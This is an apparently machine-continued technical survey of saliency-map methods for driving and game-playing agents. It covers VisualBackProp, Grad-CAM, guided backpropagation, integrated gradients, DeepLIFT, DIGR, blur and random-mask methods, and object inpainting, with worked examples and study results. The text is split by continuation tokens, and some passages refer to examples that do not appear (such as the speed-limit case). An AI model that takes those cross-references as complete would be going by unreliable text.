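$$\phi(X) = \gamma(X) \sum_{P} \prod_{e \in P} w_e.$$

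The sum covers every path $P$ from the pixel to the last convolutional layer, and the product covers the weights $w_e$ of the connections along that path. In a real network, each unit subtracts a bias and sets negative results to zero, so some of the flow is lost. Bojarski and colleagues account for the loss by multiplying each weight by $a_e/(a_e+b_e)$, where $a_e$ is the activation of the unit that the connection leads to and $b_e$ is its bias. They then prove that VisualBackProp computes

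$$\phi_{\text{VBP}}(X) = c\,\gamma(X) \sum_{P} \prod_{e \in P} a_e,$$

where $c$ is the same for every pixel. This has the same form as the flow formula, with activations in place of the corrected weights. Their argument for accepting the substitution is that small filters allow few paths, which keeps the difference small in practice. They also tried a slower version that included the weights and saw no visible difference in the maps.

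Because VisualBackProp leaves out the weights, its map doesn't show whether a region raised or lowered a unit's activation. Suppose a unit in the last convolutional layer has no bias and receives an activation of 3 from region A, with a weight of 1, and an activation of 2 from region B, with a weight of −1. The unit's activation is 3 − 2 = 1. By the flow formula, A contributes 3 and B contributes −2. VisualBackProp multiplies the unit's activation by those of A and B, which gives 3 and 2. On the finished map, B is two-thirds as bright as A, although B reduced the unit's activation.

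Even the exact flow formula stops at the last convolutional layer, so it could explain why the features there were strong but not how the fully connected layers used them.

The method's clear advantage is speed. It took 2.0 milliseconds per map, against 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and redistributes it backward, unit by unit, to the pixels. The paper describes the two methods' maps as very similar, but this was a visual judgement, and the paper notes the lack of a standard quantitative measure. The method's speed allowed NVIDIA to compute the maps on the test car's own computer and show them on a monitor during the drive.

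### Bringing in the fully connected layers

The missing layers are a practical problem for the network in *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (Kobayashi and Enomoto, 2021), which was trained to drive an electric wheelchair around an indoor course and halt at a stop sign. Its five convolutional layers shrink the image until each of the last 128 feature maps is a single cell. Averaging these maps gives one number, which carries no information about location. Enlarging that number only multiplies the previous layer's grid by a constant, which the final rescaling cancels out. The last convolutional layer therefore has no effect on the saliency map, and three fully connected layers lie between that layer and the joystick command.

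Kobayashi and Enomoto rescaled every layer's values to between 0 and 1 before multiplying, so that a few extreme activations could no longer dominate the map. They also extended the backward pass through the fully connected layers, where they set the largest 10% of the weights to 1 and the rest to 0. Setting all the weights to 1 would have given every unit in a layer the same total, because each unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

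Kobayashi and Enomoto compared the versions on a frame where the wheelchair had stopped at the stop sign. The original map was blurred across the whole image. Rescaling made it clearer and made the sign stand out. Including the fully connected layers blurred the map slightly but narrowed the highlighting on a shelf to its upper right part, which held distinctively coloured objects. With both changes, the map concentrated on the sign and those objects. They suggest that the sign made the wheelchair stop and the objects guided it around the corner.

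The map can't confirm that suggestion, because its weights are all 0 or 1 and still don't distinguish evidence for stopping from evidence for going on. Grad-CAM keeps that distinction by weighting each feature map according to its gradient for a chosen output. The wheelchair maps do have some indirect support. Another version of the controller, trained by a standard method, overshot the stop line, and the original VisualBackProp map showed it responding to the shelf and not the sign. Removing the sign from the image would have been a more direct test.

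### Comparing networks under noise

VisualBackProp depends on convolutional feature maps, so it doesn't apply directly to today's transformer-based driving models. Researchers still use it on small lane-keeping networks, often to compare designs. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) studied a 19-neuron controller modelled on the nervous systems of small animals such as worms. A convolutional part extracts 32 features from the camera image and passes them to the controller, which produces the steering command.

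The researchers added random noise to the images and compared the small network with larger ones. According to IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), a statement from one of the institutions involved, the small network focused on the kerb and the horizon and handled noise that the others could not. An LSTM, a larger network of a standard type with memory, had done best on recorded data but drove badly when the images were noisy.

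VisualBackProp calculates its map from the convolutional layers alone, without using the 19 neurons. Farsang and Grosu (2026) point out in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* that the controller influences what the convolutional layers learn during training, which is why maps differ between networks with different controllers. A map focused on the road may mean that the controller led the convolutional layers to learn cleaner visual features, but it doesn't show which of those features the controller used in a given frame.

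Farsang and Grosu compared nine types of 19-neuron controller. They computed a saliency map for each image before and after adding noise, then measured how alike the two maps were with the structural similarity index, on which 1 means identical. Each comparison used 1,600 pairs of maps. The maps changed least for the two controllers that combined the most features of biological neurons.

A stable map isn't necessarily faithful. A method that highlighted the same patch of road in every image would get a perfect stability score of 1. If noise changes what the network relies on, a faithful map should change too.

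The steering errors are another reason for caution. Farsang and Grosu found that the LSTM's maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the scene, but its validation error was 0.145, compared with 0.142 for one of the two controllers with the steadiest maps. When they gave sharp turns more weight, both errors were 0.011. The LSTM may have relied on roadside cues that happened to work on this data, or the maps may have highlighted features that its controller ignored. Driving tests can at least show whether a network copes with noise. In *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (2024), a network with 64 neurons drove off the road under noise even though its measured results looked good.

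## Weighting activations by gradients

A gradient ties a saliency map to one chosen output. The backward pass starts at that output, for example the braking score, and runs through the fully connected layers that VisualBackProp leaves out. The weights and their signs therefore affect the map, so braking and steering can have different maps for the same frame.

### Pixel gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made saliency maps of image classifiers from the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel. For a target output $f$, the usual score of pixel $i$ is

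$$S_i = \max_c \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,c}}\right|,$$

where $c$ stands for the red, green or blue value. Each gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change in one pixel. The method works for any network that gradients can pass through, including transformers.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that these maps tend to be noisy. One cause is the ReLU, which sets a unit's negative results to zero. A gradient passes through a ReLU only when its input is positive, so a tiny change in brightness can switch the ReLU on or off and make a pixel's gradient jump while the output barely changes. Neighbouring pixels also affect the output through partly different units, so their gradients can differ in size and even in sign.

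Gradients vanish where the output has saturated, as on the flat part of the logistic curve. The same happens to the agent that brakes for either a pedestrian $p$ or the brake lights of the car ahead $b$:

$$f = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - p - b)$$

Each cue is 1 when present and 0 when absent. With both present, the braking score is at its maximum of 1 and the ReLU is off, so both gradients are 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network of this form to show that gradients and the removal of single cues both miss the score's dependence on the cues.

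### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to the feature maps, where there is less noise and each activation represents something closer to an object. Grad-CAM works as follows:

1. Run the network and store the feature maps $A^k$ of one convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Compute the gradient of the target output $y$ with respect to every activation in those maps.
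3. Average the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each map to get one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. Add up the weighted maps and set negative results to zero:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

5. Enlarge $L$ to the size of the image.

Take a layer with two feature maps:

$$A^1 = \begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{bmatrix}$$

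If the weights for braking are 0.5 and −0.25, the map for braking lights up the top left:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

If the weights for steering are 0.1 and 0.5, the brightest cell is at the bottom right:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\begin{bmatrix}0.2&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}0.2&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix}$$

Averaging the two feature maps, as VisualBackProp does within a layer, would make the bottom right twice as bright as the top left for both outputs.

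Selvaraju and colleagues apply the final ReLU to keep only the features that support the chosen class. Without it, their maps sometimes highlighted other objects too.

The averaging in step 3 suits image classification, where a dog has the same label anywhere in the image, better than it suits steering. Suppose one feature map responds to parked cars. Its gradient for steering is +0.4 on the left side of the image, because a car there makes the agent steer right, and −0.4 on the right side. If the two sides are the same size, the average is zero and parked cars disappear from the saliency map, although they influence the steering. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient would keep the cars on both sides, with opposite signs. That product also estimates how much the output would change if the activation were zero. Averaging the gradients loses this interpretation.

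Selvaraju and colleagues used 2,510 photographs to compare their Grad-CAM maps with the effect of masking patches of the image. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the map and the masking test rank the patches identically, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an earlier method. They present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful. It is more faithful than the alternatives they tested, but a correlation of 0.254 is still weak agreement.

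### Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM's maps are as coarse as the layer they come from. Guided backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, produces sharp detail at the level of pixels by changing the backward pass. Let $z$ be the input to a ReLU and $g$ the gradient that arrives from the layer above. Ordinary backpropagation passes $g$ on if $z$ is positive. Guided backpropagation also requires $g$ to be positive:

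$$g_{\text{passed on}} = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } z > 0 \text{ and } g > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The result is not a true gradient. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel stands out only if it connects to the output through a path on which every unit is active and every step has a positive effect.

This rule can hide a real cause of braking. Suppose a hidden unit responds to clear road and lowers the braking score. A pedestrian reduces the unit's activation without switching it off, which raises the braking score. An ordinary gradient includes this effect, because the two negative effects multiply to a positive one. Guided backpropagation leaves it out of the map, because the gradient arriving at the clear-road unit is negative and is set to zero.

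Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. The result combines Grad-CAM's dependence on the chosen output with the detail of guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers maps of photographs that contained two kinds of object and asked which kind each map depicted. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone, whose maps for a cat and a dog in the same picture looked nearly identical.

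### A racing agent in Gran Turismo

The most detailed use of Guided Grad-CAM on an agent with continuous actions comes from a video game. In *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to set the fastest possible lap with no other cars on the track. Ten times a second, the agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and 17 numbers that describe the car's velocity, acceleration and recent controls. It outputs a change in steering angle of up to 3 degrees either way and a pedal value from −1 (full brake) to +1 (full throttle). At the Monza circuit, it beat the fastest of more than 130,000 human players in 94% of its laps.

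For each action, the network outputs the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution. Vasco and colleagues took the mean steering change as the target output and computed its gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer, which has 512 feature maps of 4 by 4 cells. They combined those maps as in Grad-CAM. In a separate backward pass, they computed the gradient with respect to the pixels, removed the negative values and multiplied the result by the Grad-CAM map. The Grad-CAM map has only 16 blocks, so all the fine detail in the final maps comes from the pixel gradients.

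On long straights, the maps highlighted distant features such as the horizon and the tree line. In chicanes and tight bends, they highlighted the nearby kerbs, first at the inside of the immediate curve and then on the opposite side. Vasco and colleagues note that racing drivers' gaze follows a similar pattern. This similarity makes the maps plausible but isn't evidence that they are faithful.

The maps also highlighted the rear-view mirror, which is odd because the car was alone on the track. The researchers suggest that the agent used the view behind it to work out where it was on the circuit. They trained another agent with the mirror blacked out, and it still consistently beat the human record, so the task doesn't require the mirror. The original agent may still have relied on it. Blacking out the mirror for that agent would have tested this directly.

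An agent trained without images could not drive at all. Agents given greyscale or 32-by-32-pixel images could drive, but more slowly than the original agent. These ablations show that the agent needs vision, but not which parts of the image it uses.

A test with black pixels comes closer. When Vasco and colleagues blackened randomly chosen pixels, the agents consistently completed laps with up to 10% of the image missing, but completed none at 20%. Blackening only the pixels that the maps highlighted, about 5% of the image at most, sharply reduced how far the agents got. The highlighted pixels clearly mattered more than scattered ones, but they probably lay in clusters, and a cluster of black pixels can hide an object that scattered ones would leave recognisable. Blackening clusters of the same size elsewhere in the image would have been a fairer comparison.

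### What positive-only maps hide

The published Gran Turismo maps show only positive gradients of the steering change. If positive means right, then in a left-hand bend such a map highlights the regions that push the steering to the right, against the action the agent took. Similarly, a positive-only map of the pedal value would highlight the regions that favor accelerating, even during hard braking.

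As a partial remedy, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients and compute a second map. In the example with two feature maps, the braking weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and the second map highlights the bottom right as evidence against braking. It doesn't restore the signals that guided backpropagation discards at hidden units, such as the effect of the pedestrian on the clear-road unit.

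Removing negative gradients at the pixels can also hide objects that influenced the action. A dark car on pale asphalt can push the steering to the right because its pixels are darker than the road. Darkening those pixels increases the steering output, so their gradients are negative. Filtering out negative values erases the car from the map but keeps a white car with the same effect.

### Differences from a reference image

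Saturation defeats any method that looks only at the slope at the current image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid it by choosing a reference image $x'$ and adding up the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual image $x$. Their method, integrated gradients, gives pixel $i$ the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

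The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the two outputs. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over 20 to 300 steps. If the scores don't add up to the difference, the average needs more steps.

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also explains the difference from a reference but needs only one backward pass. It runs the network on both images and records how much each unit's activation differs. At a ReLU, its basic rule replaces the slope with the ratio of two differences:

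$$m = \frac{\Delta\,\text{output}}{\Delta\,\text{input}}$$

It then multiplies these ratios backward through the layers, as backpropagation does with gradients. For the agent that brakes for either a pedestrian or brake lights, with an empty road as the reference, the input to the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so $m = 0.5$. Each cue gets a score of 0.5, although both gradients are zero.

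Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output value and shares it out backward. A unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ passes it to the units below in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is an activation and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that, apart from adjustments for numerical stability and a scaling factor, the method's original rules give the same result as multiplying each pixel by its gradient. The implicit reference is an image of zeros, but the gradient is still computed at the actual image. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore give the original rules too much credit when they group the method with DeepLIFT as one that avoids saturation by using a reference.

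The choice of reference can decide whether the pedestrian appears on the map at all:

| Method | Pedestrian | Brake lights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Removing one cue at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, original rule | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, reference: empty road | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, reference: brake lights only | 0 | 0 |

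The second-to-last row shows why the agent brakes here when it wouldn't on an empty road, and the last row shows what the pedestrian added to a scene that already contained brake lights. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" The reference can be a default image or, as *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) suggests, one chosen for a specific property. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes extensions of both methods that use many references instead of one.

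Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition, because it contains no objects and the class score is near zero. Black is a poor default for driving. A black pixel equals its reference, so $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and the pixels of a black car get a score of zero. A steering output near zero also means "drive straight ahead", which is itself an action. The line from black to the actual image also passes through progressively brighter versions of the scene. Vasco and colleagues found that their racing agent could not complete a lap at a different time of day from its training, so some of the gradients along the line would come from lighting in which an agent like theirs can't drive.

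Even with the same reference, the methods can give different scores. In the earlier example, the car ahead limits the agent to 30 km/h and the bend limits it to 40. With 50 as the reference for both, Shapley values assign −15 km/h to the car and −5 to the bend, whereas integrated gradients assign all −20 to the car, because its limit is the lower one all along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case and call the choice between the results somewhat subjective. DeepLIFT's basic rule can also give all the credit to one input in such cases, so Shrikumar and colleagues devised a second rule to share it. Another drawback of DeepLIFT is that it can give different scores for two networks that produce identical outputs for every image but calculate them differently. Integrated gradients avoid this because they depend only on the function that the network computes.

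### Early tests on game-playing agents

Before the Gran Turismo study, Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, applied Grad-CAM to the raw score of the chosen action. In Pong, the map of a partly trained agent followed the ball, and the agent moved to match it. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent kept dying because it never surfaced for oxygen, and the maps showed no strong response at the oxygen bar. Weitkamp and colleagues suggest that the agent may never have connected the emptying bar with the end of the game.

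Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) weaken that inference in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, which compared six gradient methods on several agents playing Breakout and Seaquest. Grad-CAM failed to highlight the oxygen bar, whereas guided backpropagation highlighted it for an agent that had never learned to surface. A dark oxygen bar on a Grad-CAM map may therefore reflect a limitation of the method. The two studies used different agents, so Weitkamp and colleagues may still be right about theirs.

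Rosynski and colleagues found plain gradients too noisy to be very useful. Guided backpropagation was the most stable method, meaning that its highlights appeared in most frames of a video. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps, was unstable because the Grad-CAM maps were often inverted, with zeros over the important objects. Multiplying by these zeros erased whatever guided backpropagation had found there.

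They also looked for a link between the Grad-CAM maps and the agent's actions. They expected a particular fish to stand out when the submarine moved towards or away from it, but found no such link. This is discouraging, because Grad-CAM's main advantage is that it explains a chosen action. However, they judged the maps by eye and mostly used the first convolutional layer, whereas Grad-CAM normally uses the last.

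Guided backpropagation helped the researchers find two programming errors that an agent's score alone would not have revealed. The agent was scoring well, but the gradients in the part of its network that estimates the state value were strong and chaotic. The researchers traced this to a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging two parts of the network.

### DIGR: training a policy for clearer maps

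Xing and colleagues measured the trade-off between speed and clarity on their motorway agent in CARLA, which received a new camera frame every 0.05 seconds. A plain gradient map took 0.0021 seconds but was hard to interpret. A clearer map, made by blurring the image one region at a time and measuring the change in the action probabilities, took 0.97 seconds. In that time, 19 more frames arrived, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second would have covered 29 metres. Integrated gradients with the 50 steps they used would take roughly 0.1 seconds if each step took as long as a plain gradient and the steps ran one after another, which is also too slow to run on every frame.

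Their solution, DIGR (Distillation with selective Input Gradient Regularization), changes the agent instead of the mapping method. They first made blur maps of the trained policy for 2,500 CARLA frames. Then they trained a new policy, starting from random weights, to minimise two quantities together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,B_i \le 0.1} G_i \;+\; \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}}\big)$$

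$B_i$ is the old policy's blur score for pixel $i$ and $G_i$ is the new policy's gradient score, both scaled to a maximum of 1. The first term penalises gradients wherever blurring had little effect on the old policy. The second keeps the new policy's action probabilities close to the old one's, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. After training, plain gradient maps of the new policy highlighted the surrounding vehicles, and each map still took 0.0021 seconds to compute.

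Xing and colleagues also compared the methods on a small grid game in which a red agent must fetch a green object. They counted the agent and the object as important and the empty squares as unimportant, then calculated the AUC, the probability that a method scores an important location above an unimportant one:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.686 |
| Plain gradient | 0.840 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.900 |
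| Blurring | 0.989 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.993 |
| Plain gradient of the DIGR policy | 0.997 |

The scores measure agreement with what the researchers expected to matter, so they are closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

A DIGR map does not explain the original policy. Two policies can choose the same actions in every training frame and still rely on different evidence. If lit brake lights always coincide with a car growing larger in the image, one policy may respond to the lights and the other to the size. The penalty term pushes the new policy towards the same image regions, but it can't distinguish these two cues because the lights and the car occupy the same region.

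Xing and colleagues' own results show that the policies differ. The new one was much more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the image designed to disrupt the agent. It must therefore respond differently to small changes, and a gradient measures that response.

If a developer deploys the new policy, its gradient map describes the agent that is driving. The map still has the ordinary weaknesses of a gradient, and the training adds another. The penalty can flatten the network's response to small changes in a region without removing its response to large ones, in which case the map would leave out a region the agent depends on. If the original policy was driving when a car crashed, an investigator needs a map of that policy.

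### Adapting a steering model to left-hand traffic

Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, used integrated gradients to study how PilotNet adapts from American to Australian roads. They trained one version on American images and another on mirror images of the same roads. They then trained a copy of each further on 30,000 frames from Queensland highways. For a random sample of test images, they calculated what share of the saliency fell to the left of the lane, inside it and to the right, leaving out the sky and other background:

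| Training of PilotNet | Left | Centre | Right | Mean squared steering error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 25.3% | 42.2% | 32.5% | 343.59 |
| Mirrored American | 75.0% | 21.0% | 4.4% | 930.03 |
| American, then Australian | 41.2% | 48.5% | 10.3% | 4.17 |
| Mirrored American, then Australian | 53.4% | 27.0% | 19.2% | 3.51 |

Mehraban and colleagues interpret the shift to the left in the last row as a sign of successful adaptation. But the version with the largest share on the left steered worst, and the same happened with a deeper network, ResNet. The share on the left therefore doesn't measure how well a model has adapted. The steering errors showed which version was best, and the maps described where its evidence lay. Even that description is incomplete, because the paper doesn't state which reference image the integrated gradients used.

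The maps also couldn't explain why the mirrored version failed. Its predictions correlated negatively with the correct steering angles (−0.47), so it tended to steer the wrong way. Mehraban and colleagues blame reversed signs and other features that mirroring distorts. But the paper doesn't mention reversing the recorded steering angles to match the mirrored images. If they weren't reversed, the network would have learned to steer right where the road bends left, which could also explain the failure. Shares of saliency have no plus or minus sign, so they could look the same whether the lane marking steered the car the right way or the wrong way.

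## Altering the image and measuring the change in action

The saliency shares from Mehraban and colleagues cannot show what their network would have done without the lane marking. To find out, an analyst has to alter the marking and run the network again. The result depends on what replaces the marking, such as a blur, a black patch or a realistic stretch of bare road.

### Blurring one patch at a time

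Greydanus and colleagues blurred a small spot in a video game frame, ran the agent on the result, and repeated this across the frame. For a spot centred on pixel $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

$$x^{(i,j)} = x \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + B(x) \odot M_{ij}.$$

Here $x$ is the original frame, $B(x)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and $M_{ij}$ is a bell-shaped mask that is close to 1 at the centre of the spot and fades to 0 around it. The centre of the spot therefore comes from the blurred copy, the rest comes from the original, and there is no hard edge between them. The score of the spot is half the sum of the squared changes in the raw action scores $z_a$:

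$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(z_a(x) - z_a(x^{(i,j)})\right)^2$$

If blurring a car lowers the raw score for braking by 2 and leaves the other actions alone, the car gets a score of 2. A change of 1 would give only 0.5, so squaring makes weak influences look weaker still. It also removes the sign, which means that evidence for braking and evidence against it look the same. (SARFA, which isolates the effect on one chosen action, can use the same blurred frames.)

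The frames measured 80 by 80 pixels, and Greydanus and colleagues blurred one spot at a time, at every fifth pixel in each direction, so one map took 256 blurred frames plus the original. They chose blurring because a grey square adds a colour and edges that were not in the scene, and a network may respond to those.

Greydanus and colleagues trained one agent on the racing game Enduro, where it never reached human level. Its saliency map highlighted the distant mountains and not the rival car it needed to avoid. They suggest that the agent used the mountains to find its way. The high score for the mountains is good evidence that they affected the action, because the researchers blurred them and measured how the agent's output changed. The low score for the car is weaker evidence that the agent ignored it, because blurring leaves a car-coloured smudge in the right place, which may be all the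 agent needs to steer around the car.

Blurring hardly changes a region that is already smooth, such as an empty lane. An agent may maintain its speed because the lane ahead is empty, yet the lane would get a score near zero. Testing the lane's influence would require painting something into it.

### Random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hid many parts of the image at once. Their method starts with a grid of 7 by 7 cells and sets each cell to 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden) at random. It enlarges the grid smoothly until it is slightly bigger than the image, crops it at a random offset, and multiplies the image by the result, so hidden areas fade to black. After running the network on $N$ masked images, it gives pixel $\lambda$ the score

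$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_n)\,M_n(\lambda),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average value of the masks, here one half. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a simpler reading. Apart from the smoothing, the score is the average output over all the masks that leave the pixel visible.

If an agent's braking score is 0.90 when it can see a pedestrian and 0.20 when it can't, averaging the braking score over the masks that leave the pedestrian visible gives the pedestrian a saliency score of 0.90. The sky gets 0.55 even though it has no effect on the agent, because half of the masks that leave the sky visible also leave the pedestrian visible. Only a region's difference from this background level shows its influence. For steering, a saliency score of +2 degrees might mean that a region makes the agent steer right, or only that the agent steers 2 degrees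 to the right under most masks.

RISE doesn't need access to the network's weights or gradients, so it also works on a commercial model that returns only an answer. Its advantage over moving a single patch around is that some masks hide two objects together, but each mask also hides about half the image. The Gran Turismo agent that Vasco and colleagues studied could not finish a lap with 20% of its pixels blacked out. RISE's masks are smoother than scattered black pixels, but an average over half-hidden frames may still reveal little about how such an agent drives with the full image.

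### Patch size and cost

The size of the patch determines which regions the map can highlight. If an agent brakes whenever at least half of a pedestrian is visible, a patch that covers a quarter of the pedestrian never changes the action, so the map does not highlight the pedestrian. A patch that covers the whole pedestrian gets the full change score, but it may also cover a cyclist alongside. Petsiuk and colleagues observed the first problem in image classifiers, where blurring a tiny region had little effect because a good classifier could fill in the missing detail from the surroundings and the remaining coarse shapes. Their method avoids a single fixed patch, but they acknowledge that its maps can be noisy when objects differ in size.

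Smaller patches also require more computation, since halving their width quadruples the number of runs. Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with a 64-by-64-pixel window that moved 8 pixels at a time across an image 224 pixels wide. The window has 441 positions if it stays inside the image. RISE used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another.

For a current driving model with 24 input images, 256 patches per image and ten sampled paths per patch, a single map requires sampling 61,440 paths. Even for the much smaller CARLA agent, Xing and colleagues' blur maps were too slow to compute for every frame. Patch methods are therefore better suited to studying recorded scenes than to live display.

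### The altered image is unfamiliar

A patch is meant to remove information, but it also adds something that was probably absent from the network's training images. If a steering network swerves when a black square covers a parked car, the cause may be the loss of the car or the square itself.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured this effect in image classification. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of images and ran ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the results. With random patches missing, it classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle. Across many images, its predictions shifted towards mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons, which all resemble the pattern of patches. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its wrong predictions were mostly unrelated to what remained visible.

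The colour used to fill hidden regions can make saliency maps unreliable. Jain and colleagues used LIME, which hides random sets of regions and fits a simple formula to the changes in output. They repeated it with eight fill colours. The regions that LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50 agreed across colours little more than randomly chosen regions would. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that grey patches disturbed ResNet-50 less than black ones, and that the shape of the mask may matter too.

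With a transformer, an analyst can avoid choosing a fill colour by deleting a region's tokens without replacing them. In Jain and colleagues' tests, a small vision transformer usually kept its original answer or gave a related one when they did this. But their evidence comes from classifiers. For a driving model trained on a fixed number of tokens per camera, a missing token might be as far outside the training data as a black square.

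An accident investigator wants to know what the agent would have done if the pedestrian had been absent and the crossing visibly empty. Deleting tokens instead shows what the agent does when it can't see part of the scene. A cautious agent might slow down because part of a crossing is missing from its view, whether or not anyone was standing there.

### Removing whole objects

Realistic inpainting comes closer to showing how the agent would have acted without the object. An image generator removes the object and paints in a plausible background. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) proposed filling regions with samples from a generative model in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, arguing that blur and noise produce images far from anything in the training data. Their maps were more compact and had fewer artefacts than those of earlier methods. For driving, the generator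 also has to avoid putting a new object in the gap, because a model that fills in whatever is likely given the surroundings might replace one pedestrian in a crowd with another.

In an early driving study, *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) built a model that predicts from about a second of video whether a human driver will go or stop. When the model predicted "stop", they removed one tracked road user at a time from every frame and picked the one whose removal gave the highest score for "go". The model's convolutional layers skip the masked pixels, so they needed no fill colour. To train the model to cope with these gaps, they also removed random objects from some training scenes in which the driver had kept going. As a result, the model's average accuracy at finding the road user that annotators had marked as the cause rose from 34.4% to 43.0% for crossing vehicles and from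 18.9% to 27.0% for crossing pedestrians.

However, gaps appeared only in training scenes labelled "go", so the network could have learned that a gap means "go", regardless of what had been there. Like DIGR, this training also produces a different network, so the explanations apply to a car only if that network is driving it.

Inpainting leaves the agent unchanged, but researchers need to check that the object is gone and that the agent isn't reacting to traces of the edit. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) includes both checks in a study of how pedestrians affect driving models. A separate object detector found the pedestrian in every original image and in 8.5% of the edited ones. Inpainting patches of empty road moved the planned path 5–17% as much as removing a pedestrian did, so most of the effect came from the pedestrian. Artefacts could account for a somewhat larger share than this, because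 bare road is easier to inpaint convincingly than the cluttered background behind a person.

Researchers now also use object removal as the standard for judging methods that require less computation. For example, *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) compares attention weights with the effect of removing each object from a planner's input.

### Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis

In July 2026, Panda and colleagues applied inpainting to every detected object in a large set of street scenes. Their method, Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis (CVAA), works as follows:

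1. From each of 210 scenes in nuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, take the front-camera frame with the most detected objects.
2. Outline each object with a segmentation model.
3. Remove one object at a time with Google's Gemini image editor, which gives 3,062 pairs of original and edited images.
4. Run NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 on both images of each pair and average its sampled paths.
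5. Measure the average deviation (AD) between the two mean paths and the deviation at their end (FD).

They ran Alpamayo 1 on the finished set of images three times, with different random seeds. The table gives the results for every class with at least 15 objects:

| Object removed | Number | Mean AD (m) | Middle half of AD values (m) | Mean FD (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 0.085–0.763 | 1.889 |
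| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 | 0.117–1.003 | 1.454 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 0.089–0.703 | 1.419 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 0.071–0.624 | 1.399 |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 0.059–0.643 | 1.318 |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 | 0.059–0.565 | 1.022 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 0.054–0.393 | 0.984 |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.284 | 0.029–0.316 | 0.759 |

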